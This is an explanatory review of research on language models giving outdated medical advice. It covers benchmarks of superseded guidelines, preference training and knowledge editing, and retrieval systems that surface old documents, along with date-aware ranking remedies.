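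A model's training can also include information from after its stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the stated date sometimes covers only the main training text, and examples that developers collect later can add information from the next few months. Training data cannot be newer than the model's release, so weights that a developer released before April 2022 and never changed cannot contain the final aspirin grades of that month, though they could contain the draft from the previous October.

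### Systematic reviews whose verdict changed

To test whether models repeat old conclusions in their answers, Vladika and colleagues collected questions whose answers had changed. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each Cochrane abstract into a question and to label the reviewers' conclusion as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the questions at least once, and the verdict had changed for 512. These 512 questions, whose labels two annotators checked by hand, make up the MedChangeQA benchmark. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger trials before deciding. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, perhaps only slightly, while increasing bacterial resistance.

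Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 answered using only what they had learned in training. The share of cases in which they chose the outdated verdict ranged from 32% for OLMo 2 to 41% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 39%. The paper describes this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all the models.

But each question has only three possible verdicts: the latest one, the outdated one, and one that is neither. A program that guessed at random would therefore pick the outdated verdict a third of the time. Over 512 questions, its rate would usually fall between about 29% and 37%. Five of the eight models fall in that range, and only Mistral 24B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 clearly exceed it.

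Even those three might do so without remembering any old review. Reviewers often start with "not enough information" and reach a firmer verdict after more trials, so a model that tends to answer cautiously would seem to have outdated knowledge. The number of reviews with each verdict shows how large this effect could be.

| Way of answering | Matches outdated verdict | Matches latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
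| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46% | 31% |
| Always "supported" | 30% | 43% |
| Always "refuted" | 24% | 26% |

A program that always answered that there was not enough evidence would match more outdated verdicts than any of the eight models did, and one that always answered "supported" would seem unusually up to date. The percentages therefore cannot be used to distinguish what a model has memorised from how cautious it is.

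Vladika and colleagues also compared scores that give equal weight to the three verdicts, which reduces this problem. Six of the models scored better against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones, but by less than five points out of 100. Llama 3.3 did clearly better against the latest verdicts, scoring 34.1 compared with 26.7 against the outdated ones. The models' explanations provide the most direct evidence of old knowledge. The researchers read a large number of them and found that models often cited reviews many years old, and that these references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

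### Guidelines whose advice changed

Guan and colleagues built 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines for TempoMed-Bench, which they published in May 2026. Most describe a patient, and each names the society that issued the guideline and the year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I do not know". Including advice that neither version of the guideline gave makes it easier to tell whether a model is remembering a recommendation or guessing.

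In one question, a 45-year-old Korean woman has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She was not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, which set the threshold at an index of 25. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors also measure the waist or body fat, and she qualifies as obese.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong alternative | "I do not know" |
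|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

(The remaining answers did not correspond to any option.)

GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average wrong alternative. For the much smaller Llama model, the ratio was below four. This is better evidence than MedChangeQA's that superseded advice remains in the weights. However, specialists wrote the outdated advice for real patients, while an AI system made up the wrong alternatives, so even a model that had learned neither guideline might pick the outdated option more often because it sounds more plausible.

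GPT-4o looks much worse than GPT-5 in the first column, mainly because it chose "I do not know" so often. When it did pick one of the four recommendations, it chose the outdated one 14% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. A patient may be better off with a chatbot that declines to answer than with one that confidently gives the old dose. The questions also gave all of these models a clue by naming a society and a year, which patients rarely do.

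The models did much worse when the question named the year of the older guideline, such as 2022 instead of 2024 for the Korean patient. GPT-5 answered 38% of these historical questions correctly, compared with 80% of the up-to-date versions in the same run. (Its score on the main test was lower, at 71%, possibly because that test also included copies of each question with the options rearranged.) The researchers suggest that training may cause models to forget older guidance.

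Models may have learned both the old and the new advice without connecting either to a date. They seem unlikely to have forgotten the old advice, because their training text repeats it so often. A model that learned both versions this way could favor the new advice whatever year the question named, but still give the old advice on some questions about today. This would explain both the 15% of answers that were outdated and the poor recall of past recommendations.

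To test the link to dates directly, the researchers next took cases with exactly two guideline versions and asked models whether they agreed with a recommendation according to the latest guideline "on or before" a given year. They repeated the question for every year from 2000 to 2026, for both the old and the new recommendation. A model that had learned when the change happened should accept the old recommendation until that year and the new one from then on. GPT-5 produced this pattern, with roughly the right year, in 3.6% of cases. In 78.2%, its answers switched back and forth irregularly. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, agreed with both recommendations in every year in 52.7% of cases.

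These figures probably make the models look more erratic than they are. The published percentages fit a sample of 55 cases, so GPT-5's 3.6% would be two cases. Each case also required 54 answers, and the categories seem to allow no exceptions. A model that made random errors in 2% of its answers would make at least one error in about two thirds of the cases. The ideal pattern also requires agreement with the old recommendation in years before the old guideline existed, so a model that correctly rejected a 2015 recommendation for the year 2000 would not fit it. The experiment shows that models seldom place a change in the right year, but 78% is a poor estimate of how often their answers are erratic.

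### A gradual decline or a sudden jump

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, and Vladika and colleagues found a similar pattern across their full set of 16,501 review questions. The average accuracy of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so the cutoffs cannot explain a decline that began years earlier.

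*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions about the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training cutoffs came before the newer version, did significantly worse than models trained on later text. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. The study concludes that the gain comes from what the training text covers, not just from model size.

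The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because they come from different comparisons. Guan and colleagues compared how the same model handled guidelines from different years, using hundreds of guidelines on many topics, while the COVID-19 study compared different models on the same guideline. New guidelines may take different amounts of time to become common in training text, from a few weeks for a famous one to several years for an obscure one. If so, accuracy on any single guideline could jump once there was enough text about it, while the average over hundreds of guidelines would change gradually.

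COVID-19 treatment is also an extreme case because doctors, journalists and health agencies wrote about it so constantly that text giving the new advice could soon outnumber text giving the old. A revision to follow-up guidance for a rare tumour gets no such attention, so a model's training data may contain little about it even if it was published long before the model's nominal cutoff.

Guidelines are also rarely a complete surprise, because they draw on trials published earlier, often years earlier, and some bodies release drafts. A model with a 2024 cutoff could correctly answer a question about a 2025 guideline because its training text included the trial behind the change. It could also get some questions right by elimination. Both would make any drop in accuracy at the cutoff smaller.

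A more serious problem with the COVID-19 comparison is that the models trained on later text were also generally more capable. GPT-5 would probably do better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on a multiple-choice medical test even if neither had seen the guideline. Finding the same pattern in two model families does not rule out this explanation, because both families improved over the same period. Researchers could control for this by asking all the models about treatment changes that happened before any of their cutoffs and measuring the newer models' lead. Only the additional lead on the 2023 changes would then count as an effect of more recent training text.

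Questions about recent guidelines may be harder, which could also explain the gradual decline. Recent changes might be finer adjustments to treatments that are already complicated. A model is more likely to have learned a guideline's new advice if its training cutoff is later than the guideline's publication. A later cutoff may be nearly enough to ensure this for a heavily discussed subject, but it offers much less assurance for an obscure guideline.

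### Accepting the new rule and rejecting the old one

A multiple-choice question lets a model compare the old advice with the new. Patients usually bring only one version, perhaps from a leaflet or a relative, and ask whether it is right. To answer well, a model has to accept current advice and reject outdated advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, measured these two abilities separately with a benchmark called DriftMedQA (also known as ConflictMedQA).

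They began with 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each one, they wrote a contradictory version that could pass for advice from an older edition. They changed the patient group, the drug, the strength of the wording or a number, such as raising the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes from 6.5% to 7.0%. Another AI model then wrote 11 patient scenarios around each version. One was neutral, and each of the other ten added a complication, such as a patient who had already diagnosed himself. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half of them with current advice.

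GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of scenarios but rejected the "outdated" advice in only 39.5%. Qwen2.5-72B had a wider gap, endorsing the current advice in 92% and rejecting the outdated advice in 28%. The much smaller Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the outdated advice, more than any other model.

A model that answered yes to everything would average 50%, because it would endorse all the current advice and reject none of the rest. GPT-4o had the highest average of the seven models, at 65%. It endorsed about 60% of the false recommendations, so its success with the true ones may come largely from a tendency to agree. A test that included only current advice would not have revealed these errors, and Qwen2.5-72B would have ranked first.

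Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself by endorsing both versions in a pair, counting only pairs where it endorsed at least one. Ministral-8B did this least, in 34% of those pairs. Larger models were not reliably better, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen contradicted itself more often than the 7-billion-parameter one on most kinds of change.

#### What retrieval and preference training changed

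The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was retrieval from a library of the 195 current recommendations. For each scenario, the system found the two closest matches and added them to the question. The right recommendation was among them 92% of the time. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here, the preferred answer endorsed the current advice and the rejected answer endorsed the false version.

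DPO compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original. For the preferred answer, let r₁ be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and let r₂ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training reduces the penalty

−ln σ(β ln r₁ − β ln r₂),

where β sets the strength of the effect and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, σ gives 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the current advice and halves that of the outdated advice, then with β at 1 the value of σ rises to 0.8 and the penalty drops to about 0.22. Ordinary training on correct answers only raises the probability of the right answer, whereas DPO also penalises the wrong one explicitly.

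Retrieval made every model that received it more likely to endorse current advice, but its effect on rejecting the false versions varied, and two small models became worse at it. Llama-3-8B contradicted itself in 45% of pairs before retrieval and 70% after, although the added text usually contained the correct recommendation. This is possibly because the correct text and the altered advice share most of their words, so a weak model may treat the resemblance as confirmation. DPO alone lowered Llama-3-8B's rate only to 43%, but DPO with retrieval lowered it to 26%, and lowered Ministral-8B's to 10%. The combination gave the best overall score for each of the three small models that received it. Guan and colleagues also found that retrieval had mixed effects, with search tools raising some scores on TempoMed-Bench and lowering others.

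Wu and colleagues used DPO to train models on 195 pairs of recommendations until the models got every pair right, then tested them on the same recommendations in new patient scenarios. The results show that a model can apply a memorised correction to an unfamiliar case, though it still makes mistakes. Because the test covered only recommendations used in training, the gains are not evidence that DPO on some guidelines teaches a model to reject outdated advice in others.

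A more basic limit is that the researchers invented the outdated advice. Guidelines may never have recommended it, so GPT-4o's 39.5% measures how well it spots a plausible alteration and has little to do with what it remembers of real older guidelines. Real superseded advice could be harder to reject because thousands of old pages support it, or easier because some newer pages explain that it has changed.

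#### Real revisions

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models on real guideline revisions. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reflected the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but included all of it in only 77.9%. The researchers examined faults in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the common ones were omitted conditions, the wrong strength of recommendation and the wrong group of patients. An incomplete answer can still be safe. Two clinicians assessed a sample of 300 answers, and of the 144 that were incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong.

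Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when a revision had changed the strength or certainty of the advice and 3.0% when it had added something new. Answers about downgraded recommendations, like the one on aspirin at 55, are therefore among the most likely to keep outdated content. Telling the model to put the new evidence first lowered the overall rate to 4.3% but did not clearly increase the number of complete answers.

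The question included the old recommendation, so this leftover content may have come from there rather than from the weights. The 5.9% is far below the share of false advice that models endorsed in DriftMedQA, probably because the tasks are so different. Zeng and colleagues supplied the new evidence and asked for a recommendation, while Wu and colleagues gave the model a wrong recommendation and invited it to agree.

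### Editing and unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch whenever a guideline changes would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to correct single facts. Knowledge editing is meant to change a model's answer on one point and leave everything else alone, but in medicine it is hard to say where one point ends. An edit for the 62-year-old with no history of heart disease should change the answer to "do not start aspirin", even if her son asks the question in different words. But it must not change the advice to a 62-year-old man who has already had a heart attack, because the 2022 statement does not apply to him.

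Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, compared several methods of updating medical knowledge in Qwen3-4B, using updates from American cancer guidelines. To find what the model had wrong, they showed it current recommendations, kept the ones it rejected and recorded what it would advise instead. They then tested the updated models on 1,992 cases that required working out how far a cancer had spread. They also used a separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, to check whether the models could still handle ordinary questions from clinicians.

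| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cancer stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuning on matched cases | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |

AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly, barely changed the staging score but cut the HealthBench score by almost two thirds. RECIPE stores corrections outside the original weights and attaches the relevant one to each question. It got more stages right, but its reasoning was slightly worse than the original model's, and it hurt general performance nearly as much as AlphaEdit did. That would make it a poor way to update a medical chatbot, because it would fix some cancer answers and spoil many other answers.

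Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples, worked best. Huang and colleagues wrote the examples as groups of similar patients who shared one list of possible answers, so the model had to learn which details separated one recommendation from another. Training on the same facts in other formats, such as short-answer questions, helped less. The grouped format also did best on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

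That is encouraging, but most of the test did not measure whether the model had lost the old knowledge. Huang and colleagues identified cases in which using an earlier staging rule would change the answer. These cases made up 2.5% of the benchmark, or about 50 patients. Accuracy on them rose from 56% to 62%, which is about three more patients, too few to show that the training had displaced the old rules.

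*MedREK* (2025) also uses stored corrections, with a method designed for medical models. It introduces MedVersa, a benchmark for making many edits at once, and reports better results on it than rival methods. Batch editing matters because guideline updates tend to bring several changes at once, and the revisions that Zeng and colleagues collected averaged more than five clinical changes per updated guideline. Keeping corrections outside the weights also lets developers replace one when the advice changes again, though the old advice stays in the weights.

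Unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a model altogether. Wu and colleagues describe their preference training as a form of targeted unlearning because it penalises the wrong advice. But the training made wrong answers less likely without deleting what produced them. The researchers froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, so removing the additions would restore the original model, including its old advice.

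Deleting the old advice completely would be undesirable anyway, because some questions, like the one about a 2015 aspirin prescription, call for it. If someone has read the 2016 statement and asks whether it still applies, the model must recognise the advice and explain that the Task Force has replaced it. In both cases, the model would have to connect each version of the advice with the years it applied. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained their models to do that.

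## When the AI looks up a document that no longer applies

Correcting a model's weights every time a guideline changes is hard, so many medical AI systems look up documents instead. The developer can then update the system by replacing a file. But the answer also depends on which file the search finds, and an outdated one can lead the model to abandon a correct answer it would have given from memory.

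### From question to answer

The developer builds an index before anyone asks a question. A program collects the documents, cuts them into passages and runs each passage through an encoder, a model that turns text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a standard setup with passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

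When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a list of numbers too. The system compares that list with the one for each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Here q and d are the lists for the question and the passage. The top of the fraction is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and the bottom corrects for their size. A close match scores near 1. The system gives the model the question and the few highest-scoring passages (five in the standard setup), and the model writes its answer.

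The formula doesn't take dates into account. Suppose an index holds the outdated sentence "Adults aged 55 at raised risk should start low-dose aspirin" and an updated version with "consider" in place of "start". In the simplest kind of embedding, each entry records whether a particular word occurs. Both sentences have ten words. The question "Should adults aged 55 take low-dose aspirin?" has seven, and six of them occur in both sentences. Each sentence therefore scores 6/√(7 × 10), or 0.72, so they tie. If the patient asks "Should adults aged 55 start low-dose aspirin?", the old sentence shares a seventh word and scores 0.84, while the new one stays at 0.72. The system would then retrieve the outdated advice first because the patient used the verb "start".

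Modern embeddings capture more than shared words, but they also have trouble telling an old version of a document from a new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions. According to *TEMPS* (2026), developers do not train the usual encoders to distinguish between times. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar candidate documents were in sets of regulations where each amendment kept most of the earlier text. The average similarity was between 0.61 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 in most older collections of time-dependent questions.

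An index can also go out of date. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for asking questions about NICE guidelines, using copies that its developers obtained on 16 July 2025. Anyone using the same index in December 2026 would be looking up guidance in copies more than sixteen months old.

### What one outdated statement can do

*HoH* (2025), a general-knowledge benchmark with 96,124 question-answer pairs, found that outdated documents made models prone to confident but incorrect answers. In September 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a test built on 317 reversals they had checked against official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The medical reversals include those on routine beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally, and on vitamin D with calcium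 to prevent fractures.

Each reversal came with a question, the current answer, the answer it had replaced, and a statement supporting each answer. The paper calls these statements documents, but for each one the model received only a line with a year and a recommended approach. A real search would return whole paragraphs, which might include a warning or the reasons for the old advice.

Without any documents, 12 models scored between 88% and 100% on 33 medical reversals that had been settled for years. On the 87 recent reversals, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, so looking up current advice could improve the models' answers.

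To measure the harm, Ahmed and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly unaided, showed it the outdated statement and asked again. Their measure is

P = (questions the model now fails) / (questions it answered correctly unaided).

Excluding questions the model had already failed keeps its existing errors from being counted as harm caused by retrieval. Vague answers count as failures, but in one check on two small models, more than nine in ten failures repeated the old advice.

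The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on 27 June 2026. It answered 83 medical questions correctly unaided, but failed 74 of them (89%) after seeing one outdated statement for each. Greater size and better medical knowledge did not protect models from this error. The failure rate was 85% for Qwen2.5-72B and 91% for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 76% and 66% for their small versions.

### How much of the effect is obedience

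Those rates depend on the researchers' other instructions to the models. In the main version of the test, they told the models to use the dated documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". They also introduced the outdated statement as the "most current" documentation, although the year next to it showed otherwise. The paper does not specify the instruction behind the GPT-5.5 result, but GPT-5.5 was very probably following this one, because the paper reports the result alongside others from the instructed version and describes the wording as standard across its tests.

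Ahmed and colleagues tested the effects of order and label separately in two small models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly unaided in every version of the test, 51 for Qwen2.5-7B and 53 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| What accompanied the outdated statement | Qwen2.5-7B failures | Llama-3.1-8B failures |
|---|---|---|
| Its year only | 37% | 30% |
| Its year and the label "most current" | 61% | 34% |
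| Its year and the order to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| Its year, the label and the order | 76% | 66% |

The outdated statement still overturned 19 of Qwen's correct answers and 16 of Llama's when it had no label or order. Adding the order raised those numbers to 38 and 35. So about half of these models' failures would have happened without the order. The researchers did not report a rate for GPT-5.5 without the order, so its 89% rate might fall by half or hardly change.

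Obedience also doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on medicine than on other subjects. GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 46 legal questions, 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policy. When told to follow the statement, Llama-3.1-70B failed 91% of the medical questions but 35% of the legal ones and 17% of those on software. The models may have accepted medical statements more easily because old treatments usually remain plausible. For example, beta-blockers still slow the heart, whereas a court can no longer apply an overruled precedent.

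Retrieval systems commonly instruct the model to base its answers on the supplied text, as Huwiler and colleagues do. Developers have a good reason for this, since a model might otherwise ignore a new guideline in favour of what it learned in training. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current statement with the same instruction, each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models corrected 97–100% of the errors they had made without it, and no correct answer became wrong.

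This success was partly because the statements were simple. When Zeng and colleagues supplied evidence from real guidelines in which one recommendation had replaced another, Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but gave the full new advice in only 41.1%.

The same order thus makes retrieval more useful when the search succeeds and more harmful when it fails. A rough calculation shows how often it can fail before a model would do better without it. Suppose that a share q of searches returns an outdated statement and the rest return a current one, which always leads to a correct answer. If a is the share of questions that the model answers correctly unaided, its accuracy with retrieval is

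(1 − q) + q a (1 − P).

This equals a, the accuracy without retrieval, when

q = (1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − P)).

Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions unaided, and 12 of those answers survived the outdated statement. It would benefit from retrieval as long as fewer than 48% of searches went wrong. For GPT-5.5, assuming it faced all 87 questions, the limit is about 5%. A model that already knows most of the current advice has little to gain from a good document and a lot to lose from a bad one. The limit would rise as GPT-5.5 aged and more of its own knowledge went out of date. (These questions are all about advice that changed. On stable advice, an old document does less harm.)

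### Telling the model the date

A model might avoid giving outdated advice by noticing that a document is old. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old advice ended. They gave four models the same old evidence and dated the question either when the advice still applied or after it had been replaced. With the 2016 aspirin statement, for example, the model should give the old answer for June 2018 and the new one for June 2023.

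Let R be the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. The researchers calculated

G = R(while the advice is valid) − R(after it is superseded).

A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches correctly scores 1. In one version of the test, the prompt gave only the dates of the evidence and the question. In the others, it also stated when the advice had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

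| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 once the prompt stated that the document's validity had ended, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

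Missing information partly explains the poor scores with dates alone. If a document is from 2016 and the question is from 2023, the advice may still be current, since many guidelines last longer than seven years. The model needs information from elsewhere to tell whether the authority has replaced the advice. With a stated end date, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models do easily.

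The two-answer format also made the task easier, because a model that rejected the outdated answer could pick the current one by elimination. In an ordinary conversation, a model that found that the 2016 aspirin advice ended in April 2022 would still have to identify what replaced it.

The researchers also examined what happened inside the two large models. They took a model's internal state at the point in the prompt where the question's date appears, using a prompt in which the evidence was still valid, and copied it into an otherwise identical prompt in which the evidence was outdated. This pushed the model strongly back towards the old answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the shift was 7.82 logits (the scores a model assigns to possible answers), which multiplied the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. Copying the state at the evidence's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no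 effect. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number passed a threshold, so they seem to do comparison in general. This evidence comes from at most 20 cases per model, chosen because the model had switched answers correctly in them.

In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models to label each medical statement as current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the date of evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated statements as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Even so, when told to follow the outdated statement, it failed 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly unaided. The labels came from a separate prompt and were not included when the model answered the questions.

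A developer could run this check first and discard any statement the model did not label current. Qwen2.5-7B's labels would have removed 77 of the 87 outdated statements and only one current one. Nobody has tested such a filter on these questions. Qwen may simply have reacted to older years, in which case the filter would also discard old advice that is still good.

### What happens in a real search

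Ahmed and colleagues chose which statement the model saw, whereas Guan and colleagues let models search for themselves with ToolUniverse and Biomni, two sets of tools that can look up biomedical papers. The models answered the 721 TempoMed-Bench questions about current guidelines, and versions of those questions about the advice that was current in a specified earlier year.

| Model and search tool | Current advice correct | Past advice correct |
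|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14. With this many questions, changes of one or two points could be chance. The largest gain was on past advice, where a search can help most because the models' recall is poor and the question includes the society and the year. Even GPT-5 with ToolUniverse got almost half of those questions wrong.

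In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the search had found the right guideline. The model then ran a web search that added other, possibly conflicting documents, and it answered incorrectly. The researchers attribute the error to the conflict, but we can't tell from one case how common this is.

Google's *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* also found modest gains from web search. It tested Gemini models on 630 patient scenarios about guidance that BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Web search raised the share of answers that followed the new guidance by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points on a broader set of scenarios. The models still did much worse with web search than when they were given the right guidance directly. They also did better with short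 excerpts than with the full text, so a search that finds the right document can still supply too much of it.

#### When both versions turn up

Since the old and new versions look alike, a search will often return both. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this, using simple non-medical facts. They gave two open models four numbered statements, one of which held the answer, and explained that a higher number meant a newer statement. When the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65, and every new error repeated the outdated version.

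The newer facts were invented, which made the task harder because the outdated statements often matched what the models had learned in training. In one case, the updated statement was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one gave the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. Medical advice creates a similar conflict when a model has mostly learned the old version, but less of one when it has already learned about the change.

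Retrieving more text can make it harder for a model to choose the right version of a statement. When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was always included. Developers who retrieve many passages to avoid missing the current one may therefore get less accurate answers.

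#### Contradictory abstracts about medicines

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied conflicting evidence on a larger scale. They took 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what side effects it has. They took the reference answers from the official consumer leaflets. They then searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for evidence and found abstracts from 1975 to 2025 for 1,074 of the medicines. They gave each of five open models five abstracts per question. Depending on the run, these were the abstracts that best matched the question, those that most contradicted the others, or those that least contradicted the others.

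The main score measured how many words an answer shared with the leaflet. It fell for every model when the most contradictory abstracts replaced the best matches, from 0.163 to 0.131 for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0.154 to 0.148 for Falcon3-7B. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2%, but the scores in its table give about 12%.

Most of that fall seems to have causes other than contradiction. The least contradictory abstracts also scored about 9% below the best matches, and the most contradictory scored only about another 4% lower. Both sets were probably less relevant to the question than the best matches. They may also have been older, because the ranking that chose the best matches partly favored recent papers.

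An answer could share many words with a leaflet and still get the dose wrong, or share few and give correct advice, so the study is weak evidence about safety. It does suggest that choosing recent papers would not avoid conflict. Contradiction scores rose over time, and about half or more of the abstracts published since 2010 scored high.

### Sorting by date

The simplest remedy is to add the date to the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tested the rule

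score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the passage contains explicit wording about one recommendation replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

For example, an index might hold three passages about aspirin: the 2016 statement, the 2022 statement, and the December 2026 article about people who stopped taking it. If their similarities to a question about starting aspirin are 0.84, 0.72 and 0.60, and only the 2022 passage mentions a replacement, the rule would score them 0.42, 0.76 and 0.80. It would correctly rank the 2022 statement above the 2016 one, but it would put the article about stopping aspirin first, even though the question is about starting it.

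In the experiment, each question had one current and two outdated documents, so a newer but irrelevant document could not interfere in this way. The researchers compared the rule with ranking by similarity alone.

| Subject and model | Failures, similarity only | Failures, with accurate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
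| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The improvements range from 4.6 to 10 points, and all but the smallest were statistically significant. More than half of the answers still failed in every row. The percentages appear to cover all the questions, including ones that the models would have failed unaided, so they are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 89%. An earlier, idealised version of the rule had eliminated the failures, which shows that a clean test can make a remedy look much more effective than it is.

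When the documents had no dates, the rule changed the failure rate by at most four points, and in one case raised it slightly. The rule never selected the current document when the dates were wrong. Wrong dates occur in practice. For example, the archive entry on the 2016 aspirin advice has a suggested citation that gives the year as 2026.

### Recording versions and validity periods

A better ranking would use the period when advice applies instead of its publication date. Nam and colleagues calculate the distance in time between that period and the date a question concerns. The distance is zero if the date falls within the period, and otherwise it is the time to the nearer end. For a question about aspirin in June 2018, the distance is zero for the 2016 statement and almost four years for the 2022 statement. For June 2023, it is zero for the 2022 statement and 13 months for the 2016 one.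 This rule works for both a patient asking about today and a lawyer asking about the past, whereas sorting by publication date would give the lawyer the wrong version.

The system combines this distance with similarity and gives time more weight when the question mentions a date. Nam and colleagues tested it on 12,000 questions about AI-written Korean regulations, company policies and similar texts. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document was nearer the top.

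| Ranking method | Word matching | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Remove documents outside their period | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| Combine similarity with distance in time | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Remove documents, using the correct dates | 0.332 | 0.277 |

Removing every document that appeared to be out of date did worse than ignoring dates. The same approach did best when it used the correct dates from the benchmark's answer key, so errors in reading the dates probably caused the poor result. If one date is misread, a filter can delete the only right answer, while a ranking only moves it down. Developers of medical systems could use a strict filter where an authority supplies reliable dates and a ranking elsewhere.

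Another approach is to record how documents are related. Huwiler and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to extract each document's title and version, then groups versions of the same document and links them in order. It also records what changed between versions, using published lists of changes or comparing the texts. The model first classifies each question as being about the content of one version, the list of versions or a change between them, and the system searches accordingly.

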